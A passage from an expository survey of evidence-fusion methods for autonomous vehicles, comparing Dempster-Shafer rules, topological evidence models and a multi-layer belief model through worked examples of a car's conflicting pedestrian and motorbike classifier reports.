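For the car's three reports, the first four steps change only the grouping, since each report leaves some ignorance and the list includes "other" states. Step 5 leads to Dempster's rule if the 0.75 and 0.45 are measured reliabilities that hold when the two classifiers disagree. The helmetless rider is a reason to doubt that they hold, and a manufacturer that finds such riders in its recordings should re-estimate the reliabilities for cases where both classifiers fire. Until then, step 6 applies, and the car can rely on "moving" and on "pedestrian or motorbike" but has only weak support for choosing between pedestrian and motorbike.

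## Judging evidence by consistency alone

The Dubois-Prade rule left the car with strong support for concluding that the object is moving and that it is a pedestrian or a motorbike. The car can reach the same conclusions without using degrees of certainty. It finds each set of reports that can all be true together and that would become inconsistent if any other report were added, then believes whatever follows from every such set.

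### Maximal consistent families

An evidence model, as van Benthem and Pacuit define it, consists of a set of possible states and a list of sets of states, which are the agent's pieces of evidence. The only conditions are that the list includes the whole set of states and excludes the empty set. The agent may have no idea which pieces are reliable. The car's list is "dynamic", "motorbike", "pedestrian" and the whole set.

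When the list is finite, a family of pieces is consistent if all its members have at least one state in common. It is maximal if no further piece could join without removing the last common state. The car has two maximal consistent families. One contains "dynamic" and "motorbike", whose only common state is a dynamic motorbike. The other contains "dynamic" and "pedestrian", whose only common state is a dynamic pedestrian. (The whole set belongs to both families and changes nothing.)

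A family supports a proposition if all the family's common states lie inside it. The agent believes a proposition if every maximal consistent family supports it:

| Proposition | Support from "dynamic" and "motorbike" | Support from "dynamic" and "pedestrian" | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian or motorbike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorbike | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian | No | Yes | No |
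| The car may drive on | Yes | No | No |
| The car should stop | No | Yes | No |

In the last two rows, the car has no belief either way on the question it has to settle, so its designer needs to specify a default action.

### Arguments and justifications

Baltag and colleagues define belief in a way that also gives the agent's reason for each belief. They build it up from the reports in steps:

- **Basic evidence** is the list of pieces the agent starts with.
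- **Combined evidence** is any nonempty intersection of finitely many pieces. For the car, this adds "dynamic motorbike" and "dynamic pedestrian".
- **An argument** for a proposition is a union of one or more pieces of combined evidence, each of which lies inside the proposition.
- **A justification** is an argument that overlaps every piece of combined evidence, so that nothing the agent has refutes it.

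The agent believes a proposition if it has a justification for it. Unions let an agent learn something from contradictory reports. "Motorbike" and "pedestrian" refute each other, so neither is a justification. Their union is an argument for "pedestrian or motorbike", and it is a justification because no evidence rules out both possibilities.

A topology is a collection of sets, called open sets, that includes the empty set and the whole set and is closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions. Baltag and colleagues use the term evidential topology for the smallest topology that contains all of the agent's pieces of evidence. An argument for a proposition is a nonempty open set contained in the proposition, and a justification is an argument that is also dense, meaning it overlaps every nonempty open set.

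The car's combined evidence, leaving out the whole set, has five members: "dynamic", "motorbike", "pedestrian", "dynamic motorbike" and "dynamic pedestrian". Taking all their unions gives 14 open sets:

| Open set | Number of states | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | No |
| Dynamic pedestrian | 1 | No |
| Dynamic motorbike | 1 | No |
| Pedestrian | 2 | No |
| Motorbike | 2 | No |
| Dynamic pedestrian or dynamic motorbike | 2 | Yes |
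| Dynamic | 3 | Yes |
| Pedestrian or dynamic motorbike | 3 | Yes |
| Motorbike or dynamic pedestrian | 3 | Yes |
| Pedestrian or motorbike | 4 | Yes |
| Dynamic or pedestrian | 4 | Yes |
| Dynamic or motorbike | 4 | Yes |
| Dynamic, pedestrian or motorbike | 5 | Yes |
| All six states | 6 | Yes |

(Pinto Prieto and colleagues print only 11 of these. Their list omits "pedestrian or dynamic motorbike", "motorbike or dynamic pedestrian" and the five-state set.)

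Every nonempty open set in the table contains dynamic pedestrian or dynamic motorbike, so an open set is dense exactly when it contains both. Nine open sets are dense, and the smallest contains only these two states. The car therefore believes the 16 propositions, out of 64, that contain both states. These include "dynamic" but not "pedestrian" or "motorbike".

Baltag and colleagues also describe belief as truth in "almost all" states, meaning that the exceptions form a nowhere dense set. In the car's topology, static pedestrian, static motorbike and both "other" states form a nowhere dense set, although they make up four of the six states. This set is negligible only in the sense that it contains no argument.

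If the movement sensor were off, the car would have only the reports "motorbike" and "pedestrian". It would believe neither, and its strongest belief would be "pedestrian or motorbike", which no sensor reported.

### Finite and infinite evidence

The two definitions of belief always agree when the list of reports is finite. To see why, let C be the set of states common to all reports in a maximal consistent family. If a piece of combined evidence overlaps C, the reports combined in it are consistent with the family. Because the family is maximal, it already includes those reports, so the piece contains all of C. Every open set therefore either contains C or does not overlap it.

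A dense open set must intersect C, so it contains the common states of every maximal family. The union of all these common states is open. It is also dense, because the agent can extend the reports behind any piece of combined evidence to a maximal family, whose common states lie inside that piece. The union is therefore the smallest dense open set, and a proposition contains it exactly when every maximal family supports the proposition.

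This method can fail when there are infinitely many reports, and van Benthem and Pacuit restricted their 2011 paper to finite models. Baltag and colleagues give an example with the natural numbers, which we can restate using a lamp. The lamp will fail on some day, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for every day n the agent has a report that the lamp is still burning on day n. In the infinite case, a family of reports counts as consistent if every finite part of it has a common state. All the reports together meet this condition, since the lamp could always fail after the last day that a finite set of reports covers. They therefore form the only maximal family, but their set of common states is empty. Because the empty set is contained in every proposition, the agent believes everything, including contradictions.

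Baltag and colleagues avoid this by using only finite families. In their definition, the agent believes a proposition if it can extend every finite consistent family to a finite consistent family that supports the proposition. The agent with the lamp then believes, for each n, that the lamp will outlast day n, and it never believes a contradiction. However, the agent also knows that the lamp fails on some day, so its beliefs can't all be true, even though any finite number of them can be true together.

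If we add the state "the lamp never fails", the older definition gives consistent beliefs. The agent believes that the lamp never fails, since this is the only state that fits all the reports. Under the newer, topological definition, the agent believes only that the lamp outlasts each particular day. The older answer seems more natural, so the topological definition isn't better in every infinite case.

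### Knowledge and misleading evidence

Baltag and colleagues define two notions of knowledge. An agent infallibly knows only what is true in all possible states, which for the car is nothing beyond the list of states itself. Their more useful notion is fallible knowledge. The agent knows a proposition if it has a justification for the proposition that is true in the actual state:

P is known in state x if some dense open set U contains x and lies inside P

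If the object really is a motorbike crossing the road, the car knows everything it believes, because the smallest justification, "dynamic pedestrian or dynamic motorbike", is true and entails every proposition the car believes.

Suppose the object is a crate lying in the road. The car has some false beliefs, such as that the object is dynamic. It also believes that the object is not a moving thing other than a pedestrian or motorbike, because this holds for both a dynamic pedestrian and a dynamic motorbike. That second belief is true, since the crate isn't moving. But every argument for it lies inside "pedestrian or motorbike", which is false. The car has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, like the people in Gettier's 1963 examples, who are right by luck.

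Michael Clark responded to Gettier by requiring that the reasoning behind a belief use no false steps. The topological notion is stricter, because the argument must also be consistent with all the agent's other evidence.

A true report can destroy fallible knowledge. Suppose the object is a moving motorbike and the car knows that it is dynamic. A detector that looks for walking legs then correctly reports that the object is not a walking pedestrian. Combined with the false report "pedestrian", this gives the evidence "static pedestrian", which contradicts "dynamic". The car stops believing that the object is moving, even though it was right.

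Baltag and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Peter Klein. Loretta correctly calculates that she owes $500 in tax and asks her accountant to check. The accountant finds no errors but accidentally leaves out the word "no" when reporting this, so the letter says that the return contains errors. If Loretta learned what the letter says, she would give up a belief that she was right to hold. Baltag and colleagues call new evidence misleading if combining it with the old evidence produces a new piece of combined evidence that is false. In the car example, the false piece is "static pedestrian". They prove that an agent knows a proposition, in their sense, exactly when it has an argument for it that no non-misleading evidence would defeat.

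In the car's case, the change is much smaller under Dempster-Shafer theory. If the walking-legs detector has certainty 0.9, Dempster's rule lowers the belief in "dynamic" only from 0.900 to 0.884. The new report counts mostly against the pedestrian classifier, which already looked unreliable after the motorbike report.

### When is Dempster-Shafer belief positive?

If a finite number of independent reports each support one set of states, with certainties strictly between 0 and 1, then the Dempster-Shafer belief in a proposition is positive exactly when the proposition contains an argument in the topological model.

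This is because, for any selection of the reports, the probability that exactly these reports are trustworthy is a product of positive numbers and so is positive. Dempster's rule assigns this probability to the intersection of the selected reports, or to the whole set if the selection is empty. After the rule discards the empty intersections and rescales, the focal sets are exactly the pieces of combined evidence. Belief in P is therefore positive if and only if some piece of combined evidence lies inside P. Every nonempty open set is a union of such pieces, so this holds exactly when P contains an argument.

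Topological belief also requires an argument, so it implies a positive Dempster-Shafer belief. The car's 64 propositions divide as follows:

| Proposition contains | Number | Dempster-Shafer belief | Topological belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dynamic pedestrian and dynamic motorbike | 16 | Positive | Yes |
| Exactly one of the two | 32 | Positive | No |
| Neither | 16 | 0 | No |

The 32 propositions in the middle row are contested. Each has positive belief, and so does its negation. They include "the car may drive on", with belief 0.560, and "the car should stop", with belief 0.170.

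Density also has a counterpart in Dempster-Shafer theory. A set is dense if its complement contains no nonempty open set. The complement then has belief 0, so the set has plausibility 1. The topological agent therefore believes a proposition if the proposition contains an argument whose plausibility is 1.

The topological agent may not believe a proposition even when its plausibility is 1. If the movement sensor is off again, the motorbike report gives "the object is moving or is a motorbike" a belief of 0.623. Its plausibility is 1, since the remaining states are static pedestrian and other static object, and no report supports only those states. Yet the topological agent doesn't believe it, because the only arguments for it depend on "motorbike", and the pedestrian report refutes them. In this account, an agent gives up a conclusion when it loses all its reasons for it, even if nothing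 counts against the conclusion itself.

The result can fail when the proof's conditions are not met. If "motorbike" had certainty 1, the belief in "pedestrian" would be 0, although the pedestrian report would still be an argument. The result also fails for a single source that assigns 0.5 to "dynamic" and 0.5 to "motorbike". These two sets generate the open set "dynamic motorbike", but the belief in it is 0 because the source's masses describe alternatives and never apply together. Dependence between sources can have the same effect. If a day camera and a night camera are never both trustworthy, the intersection of their reports should get no mass.

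### Repetition, dependence and strength

Manes (2026), in *Updating Uncertain Evidence*, notes that the topological models use only the consistency of the evidence. As a result, when a system collects reports over time, new evidence can add open sets to the topology but can't remove any. Once the car has an argument against "pedestrian", no number of further reports will make it believe "pedestrian".

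With Dempster's rule, further reports can change which object has the higher belief. Three independent reports of "pedestrian, 0.45" against one of "motorbike, 0.75" give a pedestrian a belief of 0.56 and a motorbike 0.33. A car using the topological model can recover only by deleting the motorbike report. Van Benthem and Pacuit study operations that remove evidence, but their models contain no measure of reliability that the car could use to choose which report to delete.

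This makes the topological account fragile when there are many sensors. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and each of ten detectors independently has a 2 per cent chance of producing a false report that contradicts this. At least one will do so in 18 per cent of cases, or 64 per cent with fifty detectors. Each time, the car loses its belief in the pedestrian, so a system with better sensor coverage could end up believing less.

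The topological account has an advantage when the sources are not independent. Pinto Prieto gives an example, adapted here to a criminal case with ten suspects. One witness names Anna, with certainty 0.7. Eight others each say, with certainty 0.3, that it was either Ben or one other person, who is different for each witness. Dempster's rule gives Ben a belief of 0.66 and Anna only 0.12, because any two of the eight witnesses agree only on Ben. The topological agent believes only that it was Anna or Ben.

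The figure of 0.66 is reasonable if the eight witnesses are independent. But if they are all repeating the same rumour, so that either all of them are right or none of them tells us anything, the correct beliefs are 0.62 for Anna and 0.11 for Ben, which puts Anna ahead instead. The topological account never assumes independence, so its belief is "Anna or Ben" in both situations. An investigator who knew that the witnesses were independent would lose a lot of information by using it, but it might suit one who had no idea where the stories came from.

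Pooling evidence can also remove beliefs. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) extends the account to groups of agents and points out that evidence can be false even when nothing contradicts it. Suppose one car has only the motorbike classifier and believes "motorbike", while another has only the pedestrian classifier and believes "pedestrian". If they share their reports, both will believe only "pedestrian or motorbike". Each car's belief is now less definite, but accuracy has improved because at least one of the original beliefs was false.

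### Ranking without numbers

A designer who doesn't trust any of the certainties may still be sure that the movement sensor is more reliable than the motorbike classifier, and the motorbike classifier more reliable than the pedestrian one. Comparative logics are formal systems for reasoning with such rankings.

David Harmanec and Petr Hájek presented one in 1994, which Pinto Prieto takes as a starting point. Its basic statements have the form "belief in Q is at least as strong as belief in P". Under its rules, we can compare any two propositions, the comparisons are transitive, and no proposition gets less belief than one that implies it. The most distinctive rule concerns three propositions A, B and C, where A lies inside B and C has no state in common with B:

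if Bel(B) > Bel(A), then Bel(B or C) > Bel(A or C)

This holds because belief in B can exceed belief in A only if some focal set lies inside B but not inside A. That focal set contains a state in B that is outside A. The state is also outside C, so the focal set lies inside "B or C" but not inside "A or C".

In probability theory, if B is more probable than A, it stays more probable when we add to both a set C that overlaps neither. This holds even if A doesn't lie inside B, because adding C raises both probabilities by the same amount. For belief functions, this can fail when A doesn't lie inside B. Suppose a source gives 0.3 to "dynamic motorbike", 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to ignorance. The belief in a dynamic motorbike is 0.3 and the belief in a dynamic pedestrian is 0. If we add the state "static pedestrian" to both, the belief in the motorbike set is still 0.3, but the belief in the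 pedestrian set rises to 0.6, because that set now contains both pedestrian states.

Harmanec and Hájek's logic compares beliefs but has no representation of the evidence behind them. Pinto Prieto and Aybüke Özgün therefore add a second comparison, which ranks propositions by the certainty of the reports that support them. For each proposition, we list the certainties of all the reports that lie inside it. One proposition ranks at least as high as another if its best report is at least as certain as the other's best, and its worst report is at least as certain as the other's worst. A proposition with no report inside it ranks below all those that have one. For the car, this gives the following lists:

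| Proposition | Reports inside it | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Dynamic | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dynamic or pedestrian | Dynamic, pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Motorbike | Motorbike | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian or motorbike | Motorbike, pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dynamic motorbike | None | | |

"Dynamic" ranks highest of these. "Dynamic or pedestrian" and "motorbike" are incomparable, because the most certain report for "dynamic or pedestrian" is more certain than the best one for "motorbike", but its least certain report is less certain than the worst one for "motorbike". These comparisons depend only on the order of the certainties, so they would not change if the sensors were recalibrated but stayed in the same order.

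Pinto Prieto and Özgün considered simpler definitions. Requiring every report for one proposition to be at least as certain as every report for the other would make most pairs with overlapping ranges incomparable. Comparing only the best reports would rank "dynamic or pedestrian" above "motorbike" and leave out the weak pedestrian report, while comparing only the worst reports would reverse the ranking and leave out the best reports.

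They also have a theoretical reason for accepting incomparable pairs. They want the ranking of sets of reports to satisfy two conditions:

1. Adding a report that is more certain than all the others raises a set, and adding one that is less certain than all the others lowers it.
2. If one set ranks above another, adding the same new report to both never reverses the order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that with six or more items, no ranking that satisfies both conditions can compare every pair of sets. Any ranking that satisfies both must agree with the best-and-worst comparison on every pair that comparison can order.

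The first condition is open to doubt, however. If another camera reported "dynamic pedestrian, 0.3", the lowest certainty among the reports supporting "pedestrian" would fall from 0.45 to 0.3, and "pedestrian" would drop in the ranking even though the new report supports it. Combining the two reports by Dempster's rule would instead raise the belief in a pedestrian from 0.45 to 0.615. Pinto Prieto defends the ranking on the grounds that it measures how certain the supporting evidence is, and that a set of reports does become less certain overall when a weak one is added. That is coherent, but it isn't the same as how strongly the evidence supports the proposition.

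The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation for the car. "Dynamic motorbike" has a belief of 0.560 under Dempster's rule, but it ranks at the bottom, level with a contradiction, because no single report lies inside it. The same goes for "the car may drive on". The ranking uses only basic evidence, and the case for driving on comes entirely from combining reports. Likewise, no witness in the criminal case named only Ben, so he ranks below Anna, although Dempster's rule gives him far more belief.

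Pinto Prieto thinks the ranking could help explain decisions to the public. In an invented example from the COVID-19 pandemic, a health authority has three findings about a vaccine: it prevents all symptoms (certainty 0.9), it prevents severe symptoms (0.7), and it causes severe side effects (0.2). Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.96 that vaccination leads to no severe symptoms, but few people would know what that number means. The authority could instead say that even the weakest evidence for the vaccine is more certain than the evidence against it. Both comparisons favour the vaccine here, but they disagree in cases like Ben's, so the authority would have to check each time.

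In 2023, Marta Bílková and colleagues published logics for comparing how likely events are without exact numbers, including some for belief functions and some that tolerate contradictory information. The same year, Didier Dubois and colleagues proposed a many-valued logic in which statements about belief can be partly true. *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic* (2026) extends topological evidence models beyond classical logic.

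### Topology for linked sensors

The mathematician Michael Robinson uses topology for a different purpose in sensor fusion, to describe how the sensors are linked. In his models, a structure called a sheaf assigns to each sensor the set of readings it can produce and includes maps that translate the readings of linked sensors into common terms. For example, a camera locates an object by its position in the image and a lidar by distance and angle, and the maps convert both into positions on the road. Robinson measures disagreement by the consistency radius, which is the largest mismatch between translated readings that ought to agree. If the camera puts the object 22 metres away and the lidar puts it 20 metres away, the mismatch is 2 metres. An evidence model would treat the two readings as either compatible or contradictory, depending on how wide a range of distances each report covers. The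 sheaf model retains the size of the disagreement, which can help engineers find a badly calibrated sensor. However, it doesn't represent arguments or justifications, so a system that uses it still needs another method for deciding what to believe.

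## Joining degrees of certainty with topological justification

The topological account does not use the certainty of the reports, while Dempster's rule gives a proposition some belief even when other evidence contradicts every argument for it. The multi-layer belief model, which Pinto Prieto and colleagues proposed in the paper with the two cars, uses both the certainties and the test of consistency. It takes a list of reports, each with a certainty strictly between 0 and 1. The designers choose how well an argument must fit the other evidence before it may support a belief, and what a group of reports establishes when they contradict each other.

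### How the model computes a belief

The model's first layer uses only the sets of states, not the numbers. The designers' standard determines which arguments count as justifications. Under the loosest standard, every argument counts, even if other evidence refutes it. Under the strictest, only dense arguments count, as in the account of Baltag and colleagues. The car has 13 justifications under the loosest standard and 9 under the strictest. The standard depends neither on the certainties nor on the proposition in question. Pinto Prieto gives the analogy of a doctor who wants stronger test results before prescribing a drug with risky side effects than before prescribing a mild one.

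The second layer uses the certainties. For every selection F of reports, it computes

δ(F) = product of the certainties of the reports in F × product of (1 − certainty) for the reports not in F

These are the same eight products the car needed for Dempster's rule. They sum to 1, and the masses of all the selections that include a given report add up to that report's certainty. Dempster's rule discards the products for "motorbike, pedestrian" and "all three", whereas the multi-layer model keeps the mass on the selection itself, so the designers can decide what contradictory reports establish.

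They do this in the third layer with an allocation function, which assigns an open set f(F) to each selection F. The empty selection always gets the whole set of states, and a single report gets its own set. For larger selections there are three main options:

- **Intersection.** The car assumes that all the selected reports are true.
- **Union.** It assumes only that at least one of them is true.
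- **Smallest dense set.** It finds the maximal consistent families within the selection, takes the common states of each family, and forms the union of the results.

Pinto Prieto illustrates the last option with a red, a green and a blue light sensor pointed at a coloured object. All three readings may be correct, but relying on only one or two of them would usually give the wrong colour.

For the car, the options differ only when the selection contains at least two reports:

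| Selected reports | Mass | Intersection | Union | Smallest dense set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, motorbike | 0.37125 | Dynamic motorbike | Dynamic or motorbike | Dynamic motorbike |
| Dynamic, pedestrian | 0.10125 | Dynamic pedestrian | Dynamic or pedestrian | Dynamic pedestrian |
| Motorbike, pedestrian | 0.03375 | Empty | Pedestrian or motorbike | Pedestrian or motorbike |
| All three | 0.30375 | Empty | Dynamic, pedestrian or motorbike | Dynamic pedestrian or dynamic motorbike |

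Other allocation functions are possible. Pinto Prieto's main condition is that f(F) is an argument that the selected reports can generate by intersections and unions, and that no other argument they generate refutes it. The empty set is the only exception. Therefore, f(F) always lies between the intersection and the union of the selected reports.

Finally, the model discards every selection whose set isn't a justification and rescales the rest:

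Bel(P) = (sum of δ(F) over all F where f(F) is a justification inside P) / (sum of δ(F) over all F where f(F) is a justification)

### Two cars with the same sensors

Suppose that the self-driving car accepts any argument and the driver-assist car accepts only dense ones. The last column of the table shows how much mass remains before rescaling:

| Car | Allocation | Dynamic | Pedestrian | Pedestrian or motorbike | May drive on | Mass kept |
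|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | Intersection | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.792 | 0.560 | 0.6625 |
| Self-driving | Smallest dense set | 0.900 | 0.1125 | 0.8625 | 0.371 | 1 |
| Self-driving | Union | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.086 | 0 | 1 |
| Driver-assist | Intersection | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| Driver-assist | Smallest dense set | 0.900 | 0 | 0.711 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Driver-assist | Union | 0.131 | 0 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.9475 |

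The self-driving car has some belief in a pedestrian under every allocation, and its designers can set it to brake on that basis. The driver-assist car has none, because every dense set contains a dynamic motorbike, so no dense set lies inside "pedestrian".

With the intersection or the smallest dense set, both cars believe to degree 0.9 that the object is moving. In these four cases, whether the model keeps a selection depends only on which classifiers are in it, so the selections it keeps come in pairs that differ only in whether they include the movement report. In each pair, the masses with and without the report are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and the selection with the report is always assigned a set inside "dynamic".

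The self-driving car's belief in a pedestrian depends on how the model treats the 0.3375 of mass on the selections that contain both classifiers. If the model uses intersections, it discards this mass, as Dempster's rule does. If it uses the smallest dense set, the mass stays on "pedestrian or motorbike" or on the moving versions of the two, and the belief in a pedestrian is only 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, the prior probability that the pedestrian classifier is trustworthy and the motorbike classifier isn't.

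The row with 0.1125 also matches the result of combining the two classifiers by the Dubois-Prade rule before adding the movement report. Using the smallest dense set gives the same result without grouping the reports by question, and the order of the reports doesn't matter, because f(F) depends only on which reports are in the selection.

If any argument counts, the smallest dense set also preserves the certainty of every uncontested report, meaning a report that belongs to every maximal consistent family. Such a report also belongs to every maximal family within any selection that includes it. Otherwise, we could extend a family without it to a maximal family of all the reports that also lacks it. The smallest dense set for the selection therefore lies inside the report's set, so belief in the report's set is at least the report's certainty.

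An example from Pinto Prieto shows the same effect. We can read its four states as four successive stretches of road, one of which contains an obstacle. The reports are "stretch 1 or 2, 0.6", "stretch 2 or 3, 0.8" and "stretch 3 or 4, 0.7". The reports about the two ends contradict each other, but each is consistent with the middle one. The conflict is 0.42. Yager's rule would assign all of it to ignorance, leaving a belief of only 0.464 in "stretch 2 or 3". Using the smallest dense set instead gives a belief of 0.8, the certainty of the middle report, and 0.432 of the mass supports "2 or 3" without favouring either. Dempster's rule also gives 0.8, but it assigns more of that belief to stretch 2 or stretch 3 individually.

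The union is of little use to either car, because it weakens even reports that agree. "Dynamic" and "motorbike" together yield only "dynamic or motorbike". (For the self-driving car, Pinto Prieto and colleagues print 0.59 and 0.11 in the union column, which doesn't follow from their definition. The figures fit an allocation that uses the intersection for consistent reports and the union only for contradictory ones.)

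### Standards between the extremes

Pinto Prieto also defines a series of intermediate standards. At depth k, an argument counts as a justification if it overlaps the intersection of every consistent group of at most k reports. (The printed definition doesn't restrict the groups to consistent ones, but without that restriction a single contradictory pair would rule out every argument from depth 2 on, because nothing overlaps an empty intersection.) Depth 1 only requires an argument to be consistent with each individual report. This is the weak denseness that Pinto Prieto and colleagues suggested for future work in 2023.

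For the car's three reports, all depths give the same nine justifications as the strictest standard. The depths give different justifications when any two reports overlap but all three together don't. Suppose the motorbike classifier is off, and the walking-legs detector reports "not a walking pedestrian, 0.9" alongside "dynamic, 0.9" and "pedestrian, 0.45". "Dynamic" overlaps each of the other reports, so it is a justification at depth 1. But those two reports together leave only a static pedestrian, which "dynamic" doesn't overlap, so it fails at depth 2. With intersections as the allocation, the same evidence gives "dynamic" a belief of 0.84 if any argument counts, 0.45 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2. No one has proposed a way to choose the depth other than by judgement.

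### Recovering the older theories

Dempster's rule results when any argument counts and the allocation is the intersection. For reports like the car's, Dempster's rule also gives δ(F) to the intersection of the selected reports and discards exactly the empty intersections, so the two methods give the same masses and beliefs for any list of such reports.

When only dense arguments count and the allocation is the smallest dense set, a proposition has a positive degree of belief exactly when the agent in the topological account believes it. If the agent believes P, then P contains a dense open set and therefore the smallest one. The model assigns that set to the selection of all the reports, whose mass is the product of their certainties and so is greater than 0. Conversely, if P has a positive degree of belief, it contains some justification, and every justification here is a dense open set.

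This result depends on the choice of allocation. With the intersection, the driver-assist car gives "pedestrian or motorbike" a degree of 0 because the reports that jointly justify it have an empty intersection, although the topological agent believes it. With the union, "dynamic pedestrian or dynamic motorbike" would get a degree of 0, although it is the strongest proposition the agent believes.

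The multi-layer model recovers the transferable belief model only in part. In this case any argument counts, and the allocation is the intersection if that is nonempty and the whole set otherwise. The beliefs are the same as in Smets's theory, 0.596 for "dynamic" and 0.1125 for "pedestrian", but the masses differ. Smets leaves the conflict of 0.3375 on the empty set, whereas the multi-layer model moves it to the whole set because the empty set is never a justification. This is Yager's rule applied to all the reports at once. The plausibility of a pedestrian is 0.25 in Smets's model and 0.5875 in the multi-layer model, so the difference would matter for a car that used plausibilities.

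This allocation also breaks the bound that Pinto Prieto derives from the conditions on allocation functions, because the whole set is larger than the union of "motorbike" and "pedestrian". We have to loosen the conditions to allow the allocation.

The multi-layer model does not recover **the disjunctive rule**, although the union allocation resembles it. Under the disjunctive rule, an untrustworthy report contributes the whole set of states, whereas in the multi-layer model it drops out of the selection. In the example with four stretches of road, the disjunctive rule puts all the mass on the whole set, while the union allocation leaves 0.096 on "stretch 2 or 3" and 0.444 on the whole set.

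To get a more informative result from the disjunctive rule, Pinto Prieto lets each report put 0.05 on the empty set. "Stretch 2 or 3" then gets only 0.002, because it gets mass only when both of the other reports contribute the empty set. The multi-layer model can't reproduce this, since its reports never assign mass to the empty set. For ordinary reports, the looser conditions we needed for Smets's model would permit an allocation that matches the disjunctive rule, by sending every selection that omits a report to the whole set. That allocation would be of little use, since it gives the car a belief of 0 in both "dynamic" and "pedestrian".

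### The horse-drawn carriage

Pinto Prieto's own illustration of why a car might need two standards comes from a video that circulated in 2022. A car on autopilot was following a horse-drawn carriage, and its display showed a truck, then a pedestrian, then a car, then a pedestrian behind a car. In the worked version, the list of states has four members: human silhouette, two back wheels, large height and medium width. The sensors produce three reports:

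- human silhouette, with certainty 0.9;
- two back wheels or large height, with certainty 0.65, which stands for a truck;
- two back wheels or medium width, with certainty 0.7, which stands for a car.

If any argument counts and the allocation is the intersection, the beliefs are 0.486 for a pedestrian, 0.334 for a truck and 0.360 for a car. (The dissertation gives 0.47, 0.37 and 0.37, which come from rounded masses.) If the allocation is instead the smallest dense set, the beliefs fall to 0.095, 0.065 and 0.070. If only dense arguments count, all three are 0.

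Pinto Prieto argues that each result suits a different vehicle. If the car only assists a driver, honking and braking for a supposed pedestrian could startle the horses or cause a collision, so a belief of 0 is appropriate. In a self-driving car, ignoring a possible pedestrian would be negligent. With the smallest dense set, the largest mass goes to "human silhouette or two back wheels", and Pinto Prieto suggests treating this as a sign of an unfamiliar object that shares features with several known ones. The car could then slow down and keep its distance without honking or stopping.

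The example lists features as states, but features can occur together. *FNBT* (2025), a proposal for fusing reports when the true state may be missing from the list, restates Shafer's requirement that states be mutually exclusive. A carriage with a coachman has a human silhouette, two back wheels and a large height. The calculation treats the silhouette and the wheels as contradictory, which produces a conflict of 0.8055. This also changes the meaning of the largest mass, because a set containing "human silhouette" and "two back wheels" means that one or the other is present. An unfamiliar object with both features would need a state in which both are true.

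We can repair the example by having each state specify which of the four features are present, giving 16 states. Pinto Prieto explains the truck and car reports as pairs of features that occur together, so they become "two back wheels and large height" and "two back wheels and medium width". All three reports can now be true at once, so the conflict is 0. The belief that the object has both a human silhouette and two back wheels is 0.9 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.3) = 0.8055, the same mass that the original version counted as conflict.

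Alternatively, the states can be types of vehicle and road user, including "carriage". The silhouette then fits a pedestrian, motorbike, bicycle or carriage, the second report fits a truck or carriage, and the third a car or carriage. Any two reports share only "carriage", so the belief in a carriage is the probability that at least two reports are trustworthy, which is 0.851. In both versions Dempster's rule gives a clear answer without any choice of standard. The confused display supports using a longer list of states more than it supports the multi-layer model.

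### Support that the strict standard discards

The example with the motorbike and the pedestrian doesn't have this defect, because its six states are exclusive. The choice of standard affects the result here, and the dense-only standard has a serious drawback. Suppose that a person really is crossing, the pedestrian classifier reports this with certainty 0.99, and the motorbike classifier reports a motorbike with certainty 0.05. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.99 that there is a pedestrian. The driver-assist car gives 0 and, if its alarm depends on belief, stays silent. If the motorbike classifier had reported nothing, the car's belief would have been 0.99. As in the purely topological account, even a contradicting report with certainty 0.0001 would silence the alarm.

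Pinto Prieto and colleagues wanted the driver-assist car to warn the driver only when uncontradicted evidence supports danger with fairly high certainty, and the model does this. But in their example, a simpler design would make the two cars differ in the same way. Both cars could use Dempster's rule, with the self-driving car braking at a belief of 0.1 in a pedestrian and the driver-assist car raising the alarm only at 0.5. At a belief of 0.170, only the self-driving car would react, and at 0.99 both would. The strict standard has an advantage over thresholds mainly when the designers don't trust the certainties, because it assigns 0 to a contested proposition whatever those certainties are.

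The rescaling is harder to defend. Dempster's rule discards only cases that the reports make impossible. The dense-only standard also rules out possible cases, such as the one with mass 0.37125 in which the movement sensor and the motorbike classifier are trustworthy and the pedestrian classifier isn't. With the smallest dense set, it keeps the case in which both classifiers are trustworthy, which cannot happen if trustworthy reports are true. The driver-assist car's belief of 0.711 in "pedestrian or motorbike" comes entirely from such cases.

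As a result, adding a report that implies a proposition can lower the belief in it. Suppose "motorbike" and "pedestrian" each had certainty 0.3. Each report on its own implies "pedestrian or motorbike", so the two together should support it to at least 0.3. But the model discards the selections with only one classifier, which leaves a mass of 0.09 for both and 0.49 for neither. The belief is therefore 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16.

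One remedy would be to enlarge the sets that fail the standard instead of discarding them. Let M be the smallest dense set for all the reports, and replace f(F) by its union with M. Every set is then dense, so no rescaling is needed. With the smallest dense set as the allocation, the driver-assist car would believe "dynamic" to degree 0.9, "pedestrian or motorbike" to 0.8625 and "pedestrian" to 0. In the example with two certainties of 0.3, "pedestrian or motorbike" would get 0.51. Positive belief would still coincide with topological belief, and each proposition the agent believes would have the same degree as in the self-driving car. The contested pedestrian would still get 0.

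The car also hasn't ruled out a pedestrian when its belief in one is 0. Every dense set contains a dynamic pedestrian, so the plausibility of a pedestrian in the driver-assist car is 1. If the alarm used the pignistic probability, which splits the mass of each set equally among the states in it, the strict standard would make the car more likely to raise the alarm. With the smallest dense set, the pignistic probability of a pedestrian is 0.45, compared with 0.24 under Dempster's rule. The strict standard therefore prevents false alarms, as intended, only if the alarm depends on belief.

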